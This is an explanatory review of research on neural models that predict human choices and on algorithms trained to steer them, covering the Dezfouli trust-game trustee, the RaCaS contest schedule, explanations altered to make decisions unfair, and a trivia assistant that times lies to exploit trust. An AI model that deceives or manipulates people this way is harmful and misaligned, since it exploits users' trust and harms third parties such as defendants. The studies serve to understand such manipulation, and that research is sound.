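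Chengxing Xie and colleagues (2024) had language models play the trust game and found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, behaved fairly similarly to people. We can infer little from this about how people would treat such a model. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues (2025) tested how people do so with 3,552 participants, in two-player games where ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for the other player. Participants who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative. Dvorak and colleagues found no such drop when participants were unsure whether they faced a person or the model.

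People's caution towards machines may therefore protect them only if they know they are dealing with one. A company that wanted customers to trust its software could leave it unclear whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Liefooghe and colleagues also cite a study in which online shoppers trusted a website more when its design gave the impression that other people were present.

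## Models trained to predict human choices

A trustee who experiments on a real investor may lose her trust if he breaches it early. A program with an accurate model of investors could make its mistakes in simulation instead, trying thousands of repayment patterns and using only the most profitable one on people. A shop could do the same with a million combinations of price, wording and layout, far more than it could test on customers.

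A learner model is a neural network fitted to people's recorded choices so that it can stand in for them in simulations. It is useful to an exploiter only if it accurately predicts choices by people outside its data and in situations that haven't been tested.

### Fitting a network to recorded choices

For repeated choices, researchers often use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one trial to the next. On each trial the network receives a list of numbers, xₜ, that codes the person's last action, the reward it brought and any cue on the screen. It combines them with its summary of everything before, hₜ₋₁:

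hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b)

Training sets the values of Wₓ, Wₕ and b, while σ is a fixed function that squeezes each result into a limited range. The network then turns hₜ into a score, z, for each available action, and the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(a) = e^(z of action a) / (sum of e^z over all actions)

The training program adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action a person took. If someone presses the left of two buttons, the loss on that trial is 0.22 if the network gave "left" a probability of 80 per cent, 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent, and 1.61 if it gave 20 per cent. Because confident errors increase the loss most, the network does best when its probabilities match how often people choose each action.

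Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, fitted a recurrent network to the choices of 965 people who played 150 rounds online. In each round they picked one of four doors, and the reward behind each door drifted slowly between 1 and 98 points. The network used a person's last four choices and rewards to predict the next choice. For people whose data was not used in training, it predicted 72.3 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A simple learning model, which keeps a running estimate of each door's reward and favours the door with the highest estimate, reached 68.2 per cent.

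Fintz and colleagues also trained the network on people's choices without the rewards, and it still reached 69.9 per cent accuracy. Much of these people's behaviour could therefore be predicted from the order of their choices alone. They may still have been responding to the rewards, since people who keep choosing a door usually do so because it has rewarded them. They also had no money at stake, which may have encouraged them to click in patterns.

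All the models predicted choices well when one door was clearly best, and less well when the doors gave similar rewards and people were exploring. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the models to steer people, because someone who has found a much better door is hard to influence, and people are probably easiest to influence when the models are least accurate.

### Predicting choices between gambles

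The largest datasets come from choices between gambles. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions*, introduced one, now known as choices13k, with over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. They also reduced the amount of human data needed by first training a network on choices generated by a psychological model, then adjusting it with a small number of real choices.

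Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these problems to compare whole families of theories. Instead of choosing a formula for, say, the worth of money, they let a network find the curve that predicted best within each family. They trained on about 9,000 problems, tested on about 1,000 others, and counted how often each model picked the gamble that most people preferred:

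| Model | Correct majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned value for each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned decision weights as well | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network that sees both gambles at once | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

The largest single gain in accuracy came when Peterson and colleagues let the value of one gamble depend on the gamble beside it. Their "mixture of theories" model does this in a form people can interpret. It has two curves for the value of money and two for probability, and it blends them according to the problem. One of the money curves shows loss aversion, and the other looks more like ordinary expected utility. The largest and smallest payoffs, and how widely the payoffs varied, best predicted which money curve applied. This supports critics who say loss aversion depends on the setting.

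Trained models still predict people's choices only slightly better than older theories do. Expected utility theory with a flexible utility curve already predicts the majority's choice in four out of five problems, probably because one gamble is often clearly better.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, took the opposite approach and built a psychological theory into the learning program. The theory, called BEAST, assumes that people estimate each option's average payoff and add the average of a few outcomes that they imagine. According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), the imagined outcomes reflect four tendencies. Take a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with a 90 per cent chance and $92 with a 10 per cent chance. The gamble is worth $31.70 on average, and the four tendencies pull in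 different directions:

- Minimising immediate regret favours the certain $27, which beats the gamble nine times in ten.
- Maximising the worst outcome also favours the $27.
- Treating all outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble, which would then average $58.50.
- Maximising the chance of a gain rather than a loss favours neither, because neither option can lose.

Plonsky and colleagues combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision rules, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The result, BEAST-GB, won CPC18, a competition to predict choices between gambles. It also predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks and dozens of existing behavioural models. Plonsky and colleagues conclude that building a theory into a model can improve its predictions even where data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly.

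Whether such models work outside the setting that produced their data is less certain. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained networks on choices13k, which came from online workers, and on a smaller dataset from university laboratories in Israel. They then tested each network on the other group's problems. These are the typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) in the predicted percentage of people choosing a gamble:

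| Training data | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 points | 17 points |
| Online | 14 points | 11 points |

The networks trained on laboratory and online choices each predicted the other's data less accurately than their own, even though the online network had a far larger training set. Thomas and colleagues attributed much of the gap to noise in the online data. Even when one gamble was clearly better, the online workers' choices were closer to 50–50 than the laboratory participants' were, as if some of the workers were guessing. When they added guessing and noise to the laboratory network, its error on the online data fell from 17 points to 12.

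BEAST-GB may generalise better to new settings. Plonsky and colleagues report that it predicted choices in new experimental contexts more accurately than direct extrapolation from data collected in other contexts. But all of these contexts involved choices between gambles, and a company using the model to predict grocery purchases would face a much bigger change.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a single model to predict human choices in many kinds of experiment. The paper appeared in *Nature* the following year. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions and every choice. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people and covers gambling, memory, learning and planning. They used it to adapt Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small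 set of extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, to predict only the words that recorded a human response. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric average), compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models.

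They also tried experiments that were missing from the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options, not two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised model for the three-option task did little better than guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10. Centaur also predicted logical reasoning better than Llama did, but its loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only 19 per cent for the answer a person gave.

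Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to simulate players in three tasks, a test that matters more to an exploiter than predicting a person's next choice. Predicting the next choice is fairly easy when the model has all the person's real choices up to that point. In a simulation it has only its own earlier predictions, so small errors can build up. Centaur's simulated behaviour still resembled that of a human population, and in one planning task the simulated players differed in strategy much as real people do. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of people, but they cover only three tasks, none of which had an opponent trying to steer the player.

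Critics object mainly to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's behaviour is not evidence that a model shares their mental processes, and that researchers need to examine the training data before interpreting a fine-tuned model's success. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman (2025) argued that understanding cognition takes more than matching behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could repeat back 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven.

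Binz and colleagues respond to the criticism about explanation by using Centaur as a benchmark for theories, and they include a case study. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes the method, in which researchers refine a readable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues' tests on new experiments also partly answer the worry about training data. Neither reply addresses the memory test with 256 digits, where Centaur didn't fail as people do. This matters because an exploiter needs the model to fail where people fail, even though he doesn't need a correct theory of memory.

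A model like Centaur no longer needs to be large. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies similar training on Psych-101 to models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The smallest has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as Centaur.

### Predictions with reasons attached

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to get explanations from the model itself. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters write out its reasoning before predicting what percentage of people would choose each gamble. The model produced 12 answers for every problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 minus the size of its error. If 71 per cent of people chose the gamble and the model predicted 60 per cent, the reward was 0.89. Training then made the reasoning behind the better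 answers more likely.

The model was trained on 13,102 problems from choices13k and tested on 1,462. Its typical error was about 12 percentage points, which was not statistically different from the error of the same model trained without reasoning, as Centaur was. The explanations therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, but they made training much more expensive. A weaker language model did significantly worse with this method than with ordinary training.

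Calculating average payoffs and avoiding risk were the most common themes in the explanations. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty appeared less often. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices that always maximised the average payoff, the explanations shifted towards calculation, so they do respond to the data. But Zhu and colleagues expect the method to bring out theories that the language model already contains rather than discover new ones. An exploiter could use it to learn which known bias to try on a given offer, but probably not to find an unknown one.

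### Averages and individuals

A model can predict a group's average choice perfectly and still predict individual choices poorly. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose gamble B. This average could arise because the same 70 per cent choose B every time, in which case a model with enough data on each person could predict everyone's choice. It could also arise because each person chooses B with a probability of 70 per cent, in which case no model could be right more than 70 per cent of the time on average.

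The choices13k scores measure how well models predict the average choice across participants. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to individual participants, its mean squared error on those participants' new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. These correspond to typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points. Some of this error is unavoidable because one person's choices are noisier than an average, but the better theory evidently improved predictions only slightly.

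*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) shows how a good group-level result can hide errors. The networks predicted choices in a card game in which two of the four decks lose money in the long run. They matched the rate at which 617 players learned to prefer the good decks, but many of them predicted too few choices of one bad deck and too many of the other. Although the total for the two bad decks was about right, a casino using such a model to find out which one attracts players would have got the wrong answer.

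Centaur and the four-door network predict individuals' choices, because they take a person's own recent choices as input. Other researchers are trying to personalise predictions with data from outside the laboratory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* lists HumanLLM, a model trained to predict how individuals behave using material from Reddit, Twitter, blogs and Amazon, which is the kind of data a large platform already has.

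Personal profiles are worth collecting only if people's biases last. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*, measured 25 biases in a nationally representative American sample and again three years later. People's rankings on each bias were moderately stable. They looked much more stable once Stango and Zinman used each person's other biases to correct for measurement error.

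The correction makes a large difference because short tests are noisy. Suppose the true correlation between a person's bias now and in three years is 0.9, but half the variation in test scores is noise. The correlation between the two scores will be 0.45. If each score averaged ten such tests, it would be 0.82. A researcher with one questionnaire would conclude that biases are unstable, even though a platform with years of records could find them stable. The same noise may explain part of the low correlation (0.55) that Tversky and Kahneman found when their participants priced the same gambles twice.

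A person's biases can be stable over time and still vary between settings. Someone may be among the most loss averse people on the same test three years in a row, yet behave differently when the range of payoffs changes. A profile is therefore most reliable in the setting where the company collected it.

### From prediction to control

Even a model that predicts individuals well can mislead someone who uses it to choose what people see. One reason is that choosing the option with the highest prediction tends to select one the model overestimates. Suppose a shop uses its model to score 1,000 page layouts, but the layout makes no difference and half of customers would buy with any of them. If the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring layout will have a predicted purchase rate of about 66 per cent. With a million layouts it would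 be about 74 per cent, because a wider search finds larger errors. The shop can protect itself by testing the top few layouts on a few hundred real customers, which is still far less work than testing them all.

A search also tends to move outside the range of the data. Thomas and colleagues mention a well-known example from image recognition, in which changes invisible to the human eye cause a network to misclassify a picture. A learner model could have similar flaws, so that some odd sequence of rewards changes the model's choices but not people's. Ordinary test data would rarely include such a sequence, so the flaw would not show up in the model's accuracy score.

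The model may also predict choices accurately by relying on something that doesn't cause them. If a shop shows a countdown clock only on sale days, its records will link the clock to higher sales, and a model that relies on the clock will predict sales well as long as the shop keeps to this practice. But showing the clock on an ordinary day may not change sales at all. Similarly, the network in the four-door experiment could predict most choices without information about rewards, but rewards may be the only thing that a steering algorithm controls. The network's 72.3 per cent accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone could influence those players' choices by changing the rewards behind the doors.

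People may also change their behaviour once someone acts on the predictions. The students who played against Brockbank and Vul's simplest rock, paper, scissors programs learned to beat them, and a model fitted to the students' earlier rounds would not have predicted that.

These errors need not all favour the person being steered. A model trained on ordinary choices may also miss weaknesses that those choices never reveal, such as how people respond to a partner who is generous only while it benefits them.

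## Experiments in which an algorithm steers people's choices

We can only find out whether a learner model is good enough to steer people by testing it on them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained steering algorithms entirely in simulation and then tested them on 660 people in three tasks.

### Training a program to steer

The method has four steps:

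1. Record the choices of people who do a task while nobody tries to steer them, and fit a learner model to the records. Dezfouli and colleagues used small recurrent networks.
2. Freeze the learner model, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Train a second program against it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for success. This second program is the steering algorithm. On each trial it decides what the simulated person sees or receives, and it earns a reward when the simulated person does what the researchers want.
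4. Run the trained algorithm on new people.

Simulated people are necessary because training takes too many attempts to run with volunteers. For the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained each candidate algorithm for up to 900,000 steps. The human data can be easier to get, since it may come from an experiment that someone else ran for another purpose.

During the fourth step, the learner model tracks the real person's choices instead of making its own. After each choice, it updates its summary of the person's history, and the steering algorithm uses that summary to decide what to do next. This is closed-loop steering, because the person's behaviour feeds back into the algorithm's. An open-loop algorithm follows a policy it learnt in simulation and gets no information about the person.

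### Two squares and fifty rewards

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant the choice had earned one cent, and a sad face meant it hadn't. Before each choice, the steering algorithm put a reward behind the left square, the right square, both or neither. People saw only what was behind the square they picked.

The researchers fixed one square as the target in advance. The algorithm had to maximise the target share, the percentage of trials on which people picked that square. Rewarding only the target would have made this easy, so the algorithm had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. A square gave no more rewards after its 25th, and if it had ten left with ten trials to go, it gave one on every remaining trial. The algorithm therefore couldn't withhold the other square's rewards, but it could place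 them on trials when the person was likely to pick the target.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the method on Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of what each option pays and tend to choose the higher one. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.2, a reward counts as 1, and both estimates start at zero. One reward raises the target's estimate to 0.2. Three unrewarded choices of the target then lower it to about 0.1, but it never falls to zero. The other square's estimate stays at zero until choosing that square brings a reward. A few early rewards are therefore enough to keep a Q-learner favouring the target.

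The algorithm found this tactic without being given the formula. In the first half, it put a few rewards behind the target and none behind the other square, which kept the chance of a target choice at around 70 to 80 per cent. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the learner would probably pick the target. It also rewarded the target more often, to offset any rewards the learner happened to find behind the other square. On average, the learner chose the target on 73.4 per cent of trials.

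For the human version, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people from an earlier study. They then tested the new algorithm on 157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked the target on 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76.4 per cent for the learner model.

The algorithm's effect on people was 20 points above an even split, about three-quarters of the 26.4 points in the simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because the people who supplied the data differed from those who faced the algorithm. Selection probably contributed too, because the researchers trained the algorithm with 18 combinations of settings, checked each at nine stages, and kept the version that did best against the learner model.

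The researchers simulated games between the algorithm and the learner model to see how the algorithm worked. It first assigned several rewards in a row to the target. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, the algorithm used up the other square's rewards on trials where they were likely to go unseen. It also rewarded the target less often, to save some rewards for later. If the simulated person started choosing the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

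One simulated person tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The algorithm put a reward behind the other square on the next trial, just after the person had left it. This deliberately produced the hot stove effect, in which people who have given up on an option don't see the evidence in its favour.

The people in this task were probably not making a mistake. Someone who prefers the square that has produced a reward more often is following the only evidence she has, and the Q-learners, which follow a fairly sensible learning rule, were steered at least as far. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the habits of choice built into the learner model, which the algorithm exploits, can be seen as implicit generalisations of the familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the relationship between the algorithm's strategies and those biases for later research.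 Their first experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can steer people by exploiting how they learn, but it is not evidence about loss aversion or any other particular bias.

Dezfouli and colleagues also swapped the two algorithms in simulations reported in their supplement. The algorithm trained on the human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the learner model of people to choose it 58.1 per cent of the time. These results suggest that steering depends heavily on having the right model of the person, though a contest on the same task complicates this conclusion.

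### Timing lapses of attention

The second task measured self-control. On each of 350 trials, people saw one of two shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape and hold back for the rare one, which appeared on 10 per cent of trials. The steering algorithm could change only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause as many errors as possible.

This algorithm was open-loop, meaning that it used only the trial number and a count of the shapes so far and did not respond to the person's errors. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then ran the algorithm on 139 new people. The new group made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order.

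The algorithm put more of the rare shapes near the end of the task, because people who saw the shapes in random order had made more errors on the rare ones as the task went on. It couldn't put them all there, because a cluster of rare shapes would probably have made people more cautious.

An increase of 2.2 errors in 350 trials is small, but it amounts to 23 per cent more errors than in the random-order group, and the algorithm changed only the order of the trials. The size of the effect is uncertain. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded everyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. The algorithm was designed to cause errors, so this rule may have excluded some of the people the algorithm affected most. The random-order group also took part first, so any difference between the two intakes of workers would look like an effect of the algorithm.

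### A trustee trained to take the most

For the third task, Dezfouli and colleagues used the ten-round trust game, with a person as the investor and the algorithm as the trustee. The investor received 20 units in each round, worth one cent each, for a total of $2 over the game. The algorithm could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled investment.

The learner model was fitted to data from 232 investors whose trustee had repaid at random. These investors generally sent more after a generous repayment, so a selfish trustee again does best by building trust before exploiting it.

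Dezfouli and colleagues trained two algorithms on this model. The first was trained to maximise its own earnings, and 209 people played against it. It made high repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply and returned nothing at the end. When an investor began with a very small transfer, it returned up to 75 per cent of the tripled sum to encourage larger transfers.

The researchers gave the second algorithm, which 155 people faced, the goal of making the two players' total earnings equal. It was otherwise identical to the first. The trustee can equalise a round in which the investor sends 10 of her 20 units, but if she sends only 3, she still has 17 and the trustee has 9, so no repayment can make them equal. The algorithm therefore also started by building trust, but then shared the proceeds of the larger transfers.

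The selfish algorithm earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair algorithm. The fair algorithm left the smallest gap between the two players' earnings.

Dezfouli and colleagues compared the selfish algorithm with weak alternatives, though. A trustee that picks among the five repayments at random returns half of the tripled sum on average, or 1.5 units for every unit sent, which is far more than the third that an investor needs to break even. The fair algorithm wasn't designed to make money. A stricter test would have compared the trained algorithm with a simple selfish rule, such as returning 40 per cent for nine rounds and then keeping everything. The researchers also tested what the trustee earned and the gap between the players' final earnings, but not whether investors ended up with less than the 200 units they could have kept by sending nothing.

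### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the task with two squares in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* and announced a contest to steer people's choices in it. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than psychological intuition. They called designers who used models "choice engineers" and those who used intuition "choice architects".

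The contest had two tracks. In the static (open-loop) track, designers fixed the whole sequence of rewards in advance. In the dynamic (closed-loop) track, they submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 trials, too many to test them all, even in simulation.

Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the problem with simulated Q-learners. Their simple schedule gave out all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's rewards at the end. These are the target shares they found:

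| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Responds to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple schedule | 55% | not applicable |
| Optimised for a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different model | 53% | 52% |

As in the swap test, a schedule optimised for the wrong kind of learner achieved very little. It did slightly worse than the simple schedule, which used no model.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers. They assigned people to schedules at random, but sent more people to the schedules that were doing well. A rule written by hand achieved the highest target share. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) call this rule RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

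The idea came from watching colleagues try out earlier schedules. In *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the contest, Shani-Narkiss recalls that they kept saying they had worked out the logic. He and Amsalem suspected that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to see it continue. Their rule gave them one, on the target side only:

| Trials | Reward on the target side |
|---|---|
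| 1–11 | every second click |
| 12–25 | every third click |
| 26–40 | every fourth click |
| 41–60 | every fifth click |
| 61–80 | every fourth click |
| 81–100 | every third click |

If someone tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. After ten target clicks in a row without a reward, the rule switched to an easier pattern. It put the other side's rewards on the same trials as the target's, when a person following the pattern would be clicking on the target. It left any remaining rewards for the other side to the end.

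The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target on 69.8 per cent of trials. Its designers had entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, so the result didn't depend on one small group. The trained algorithm of Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost exactly the same rate on the same task, with similar workers and the same pay.

The contest can't establish Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' conclusion that people are attracted to regularity for its own sake, because RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards. People who faced it won more often per click on the target than on the other side, so an ordinary reward learner would have come to prefer the target too. Isolating the effect of regularity would require comparing RaCaS with a version that gives rewards equally often but at irregular times. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate several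 explanations, including a wish for control and a dislike of risk.

### Whether models or intuition won

The contest's organisers, however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that choice engineering was the most successful method in their task. According to Hebrew University's press release on the paper, *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including inertia and a response to trends. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition alone.

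Both teams can be right about who won because they describe different tracks. RaCaS was a dynamic entry and beat every other entry in both tracks, so the CATIE schedule can only have come first among the static entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also cite an earlier preprint by the organisers that describes the static track.

Neither result shows that one approach is better in general. RaCaS could respond to people's choices and the CATIE schedule couldn't, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with psychology or mathematics. Shani-Narkiss writes that his team's best hand-made schedule, which was based on intuition, reached about 64 per cent in the static track. That was not significantly different from the result of the CATIE schedule, which won the track.

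The best static schedule scored about 65 per cent, judging by its reported distance from RaCaS. Putting the contest together with the trained algorithm gives a fairly even picture:

| | Built by hand | Built with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | about 64% | about 65% |
| Responds to choices | 69.8% | 70% |

The entries in the bottom row come from different experiments, and each average is uncertain by two or three points. Responding to the person still seems to have added about 5 points, while using a model seems to have added almost nothing beyond good intuition. Using the same fixed sequence for everybody produced about three-quarters of the effect, so rules that stopped companies from tracking individuals would leave most of this kind of steering in place.

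The swap test shows that an algorithm trained on the wrong model steers badly, but the table shows that a designer with no formal model can steer as well as an algorithm trained on the right one, if the designer has a good intuition and can test it on people first. Training an algorithm works better when no one has a useful intuition, or when a company needs thousands of different schedules, too many to write by hand.

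Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a large effect for RaCaS, a Cohen's d of 1.16, and contrast the contest with research on nudges, where one meta-analysis found an average d of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. This comparison overstates the difference because the RaCaS figure uses each person's average over 100 choices, which removes most of the noise in single choices. Many nudges target one decision, such as whether to register as an organ donor, so there are no repeated choices to average. Calculated on single choices, the same RaCaS shift from 50 to 70 per cent has a d of about 0.4, which is still far above 0.04.

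### What steering cost the participants

Each reward was worth one cent. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly, picking the target on 40 to 60 per cent of trials, collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6. The difference puts the cost of following RaCaS at 3.4 cents, about 12 per cent of the bonus and 5 per cent of total pay, which included a fixed fee of 40 cents.

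People's own choices determined which of these two groups they were in, so the steering may not have caused the 3.4-cent difference. RaCaS saved many of the other side's rewards for the last trials, and people who were still exploring then would have found them. But people who explore more may also pay more attention, so they might have earned more under any schedule.

Comparing RaCaS with the other entries is safer because the organisers assigned people to schedules at random. RaCaS participants averaged about 25.4 rewards. Under the other algorithms, the evenly split participants averaged 30.6 and the rest 28.6, so RaCaS participants earned between 3 and 5 cents less. The other algorithms were also trying to steer people, and no group had a neutral program.

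People steered by RaCaS earned an average number of rewards that was not significantly different from the 25 expected from random clicking. The contest's reward budget, which makes steering difficult, also makes this result likely, since someone who picked the target 100 times would collect all 25 of its rewards.

RaCaS hurt players mainly by reducing the most they could earn. A player who knew the schedule could collect all 50 rewards if the two sides never had rewards on the same trial, but RaCaS doubled up some rewards, and a player can collect only one per trial. Its designers were competing for the highest target share, however, and got no credit for lowering players' earnings. An algorithm designed to lower earnings might have found a schedule that reduced them further.

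### Steering through explanations and advice

An algorithm can also steer people without controlling any rewards. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed the explanations that accompany an AI system's recommendations. In one of their tasks, people read a short profile and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI model gave a prediction, and an explanation showed how much each feature, such as education or age, had counted for or against that prediction.

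Li and Yin first recorded how people decided when they saw ordinary explanations. They fitted a small network to about 600 to 1,200 decisions per task, and it predicted between 65 and 79 per cent of decisions correctly. They then searched for the explanation that the network predicted was most likely to lead people to a chosen decision. The AI's prediction stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it overall. The method needs only the AI model's outputs and data on how people respond, not access to the model.

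The researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair. They pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In two other tasks, people judged whether texts were politically biased or toxic, and the altered explanations favoured one group over another.

Li and Yin randomly assigned people to see either altered explanations or explanations from one of two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. This is a more demanding test than a comparison with an even split, because everybody had the same AI predictions and some kind of explanation. They measured unfairness in two ways, as the difference between groups in false positives and the difference in false negatives. In the income, reoffending and political bias tasks, altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one of the two measures.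 In the toxicity task, the change was only marginally significant. The algorithm steered people, but less consistently than Li and Yin's remark that human behaviour is "easily influenced" implies.

People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Li and Yin take this as a sign that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two. Participants might also have reported more suspicion if they had been asked directly whether something looked wrong.

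The same technique could also improve people's decisions. When Li and Yin altered explanations to guide people towards the answer that was probably correct, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. It did not rise significantly in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

This study differs from the others in who would be harmed. Outside an experiment, a misleading explanation would hurt the defendant or job applicant, while the judge or manager the algorithm steered might lose nothing and so have little reason to notice. The algorithm also steers people by giving them false evidence.

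In a later experiment, the bad advice came from an AI assistant. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, talked it over, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

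In the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. In the remaining 15 rounds, an algorithm used a model of the team's trust to decide when the assistant should be wrong. When the assistant gave a wrong answer, it agreed with the team member who had been most accurate so far, if that person was also wrong. The algorithm faces much the same problem as the selfish trustee, because each lie does damage but also reduces trust.

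Thirteen teams faced an algorithm that modelled trust with a network fitted to data, and they scored significantly lower than in their first ten rounds. For the 12 teams whose opponent used a simpler formula from psychology, the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The algorithm with the network also lowered scores significantly more than the one with the formula. Like the swap test, this suggests that an algorithm steers people more effectively when it has a better model of them.

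Some of this damage would have happened without the deliberate timing, because an assistant that gives more wrong answers lowers a team's score even if it gives them at random. No team was given an assistant that timed its wrong answers at random, so the effect of the timing can't be isolated. The teams came to distrust the assistant, but according to Musaffar and colleagues only after it had done significant harm. The researchers doubt that the attack would work well in real life, because it depends on immediate and accurate information about who was right.

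An algorithm can also learn to steer people without a frozen learner model. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on records of people interacting with each other, none of which contained an example of successful influence. By combining pieces of behaviour from these records, the agent learned to steer people towards better performance, even on new tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues had considered a method of this type but preferred their own because a learner model makes it easier to see why a tactic works, though a company that cared only about results might not need to know why.

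### From the screen to ordinary choices

It is easy to steer people between two coloured squares because they have no prior preference for either side, and both sides offer the same number of rewards over the whole task. Fintz and colleagues' four-door experiment suggests that someone who has found a much better option is hard to move. Most real choices also involve tastes or habits. For example, a shopper who dislikes tea will not switch to it because of the order in which tea discounts arrive.

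People also had little reason to resist because the stakes were small. Five extra rewards were worth five cents, and finding them meant clicking on a side that seemed to pay badly. People might explore more if they could gain $500, but none of these experiments varied the stakes. In the field studies of judges, loan officers and umpires, stronger incentives for accuracy reduced the sequential errors but did not eliminate them.

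More important, participants had no outside information. The trained algorithm and RaCaS both relied mainly on rewarding the option people weren't choosing, which works only if people never hear about those rewards. Outside the laboratory, a customer can read reviews, compare prices or ask a friend who uses a rival service. This gives good protection when buying flights, which anyone can look up, but little against personalised offers that only one customer sees.

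It also explains why people did worse here than against the simplest rock, paper, scissors programs. In that game a player sees every loss and can tell that a habit isn't working, whereas someone steered by RaCaS sees smiley faces fairly regularly and can't see what she has missed.

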